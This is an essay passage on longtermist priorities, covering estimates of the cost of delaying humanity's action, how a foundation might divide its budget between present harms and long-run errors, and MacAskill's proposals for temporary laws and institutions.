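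### The long-run cost of delay

Plans to deliberate first and act later also postpone the good those actions would do. Christiano put the long-run loss at roughly a billionth of the future's value for each year of delay, so waiting a thousand years would lose about a millionth. In a comment under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he had calculated an upper bound of millions of years before humanity starts to lose an appreciable fraction of the future. The two estimates are consistent, since a million years of delay at Christiano's rate would lose a tenth of one per cent.

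On these figures, a long reflection would be worthwhile even if it helped only slightly. If bad deliberation would otherwise reduce the future's value by a fifth, a thousand years of reflection would be worth the delay as long as it prevented more than one part in 200,000 of that loss.

The dangers people face while they wait could matter more than the delay itself. Ord estimates natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out during a thousand-year reflection. That is a thousand times the loss Christiano attributes to delay. This risk counts against waiting only if the postponed steps would have removed it, as settling other planets might.

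Travel between stars would take so long that humanity as a whole would lose very little by launching a few decades late. A group that waited alone could lose much more, for the reason Stocker gives. Christiano expects people to agree on different rules before anyone leaves the solar system.

Neither estimate includes the harm that delay does to people alive now, which is the subject of Bostrom's paper on timing. The loss from even billions of preventable deaths would be tiny compared with the far future's value, so anyone who thinks living people have a special claim has to count this harm separately.

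### Choosing without a single scale

Under the formula, a small change of opinion about how long the error would last can justify moving the foundation's whole budget. Suppose $4 million would prevent one billionth of the loss. The cures then do more good than the other programme only if the error would last less than 25,000 years on average, and nobody can estimate the duration that precisely.

The foundation could instead set aside, say, 70 per cent of its money for reducing present harms and 30 per cent for preventing lasting errors, and compare projects only within each share. Its staff would never have to decide how many cures are worth a given reduction in the risk of derailment. The trustees would still have to choose the shares, and they might reasonably disagree. Dividing the money also makes sense if the best projects in each field need only a few million dollars, because any further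 money would go to weaker ones.

Some projects both reduce near-term harms and help prevent long-run errors. Suppose independent laboratories that test drinking water would save 400 people, adding 20,000 years of life, and also make it harder for a government to hide its mistakes. The laboratories would match the cures if their long-run effects were worth only another 30,000 years of life. They would still save the 400 people if they had no long-run effects.

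Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, includes several proposals that could reduce both near-term harms and the risk of long-run errors. For instance, governments could require AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and armies could buy their AI from several companies so that no single supplier controlled it. These measures would protect people from dictatorship in the next few years and make a permanent one less likely. MacAskill warns that some of his proposals might not be good in the short term, and that many could prove misguided or even harmful. The same project is also unlikely to be the best for both aims, so a foundation that insists on serving both will probably do less for each than a specialist could.

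When people don't know which long-run outcome is best, they can try to avoid settling the question too early. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. In the 1960s, the countries that created Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary start made other countries more willing to join the United States. Regular renewal would also address inattention, which Freitas-Groff thinks keeps many American laws in force.

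Expiry dates can remove good laws as well as bad ones. If every law lapsed after 19 years, a ban on slavery would come up for renewal five times a century, and its supporters would have to win every time. MacAskill recommends temporary commitments especially for questions people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use the resources of space. Legislators would still have to judge which questions those are, and people who are confidently wrong about a question would be the least likely to include it.
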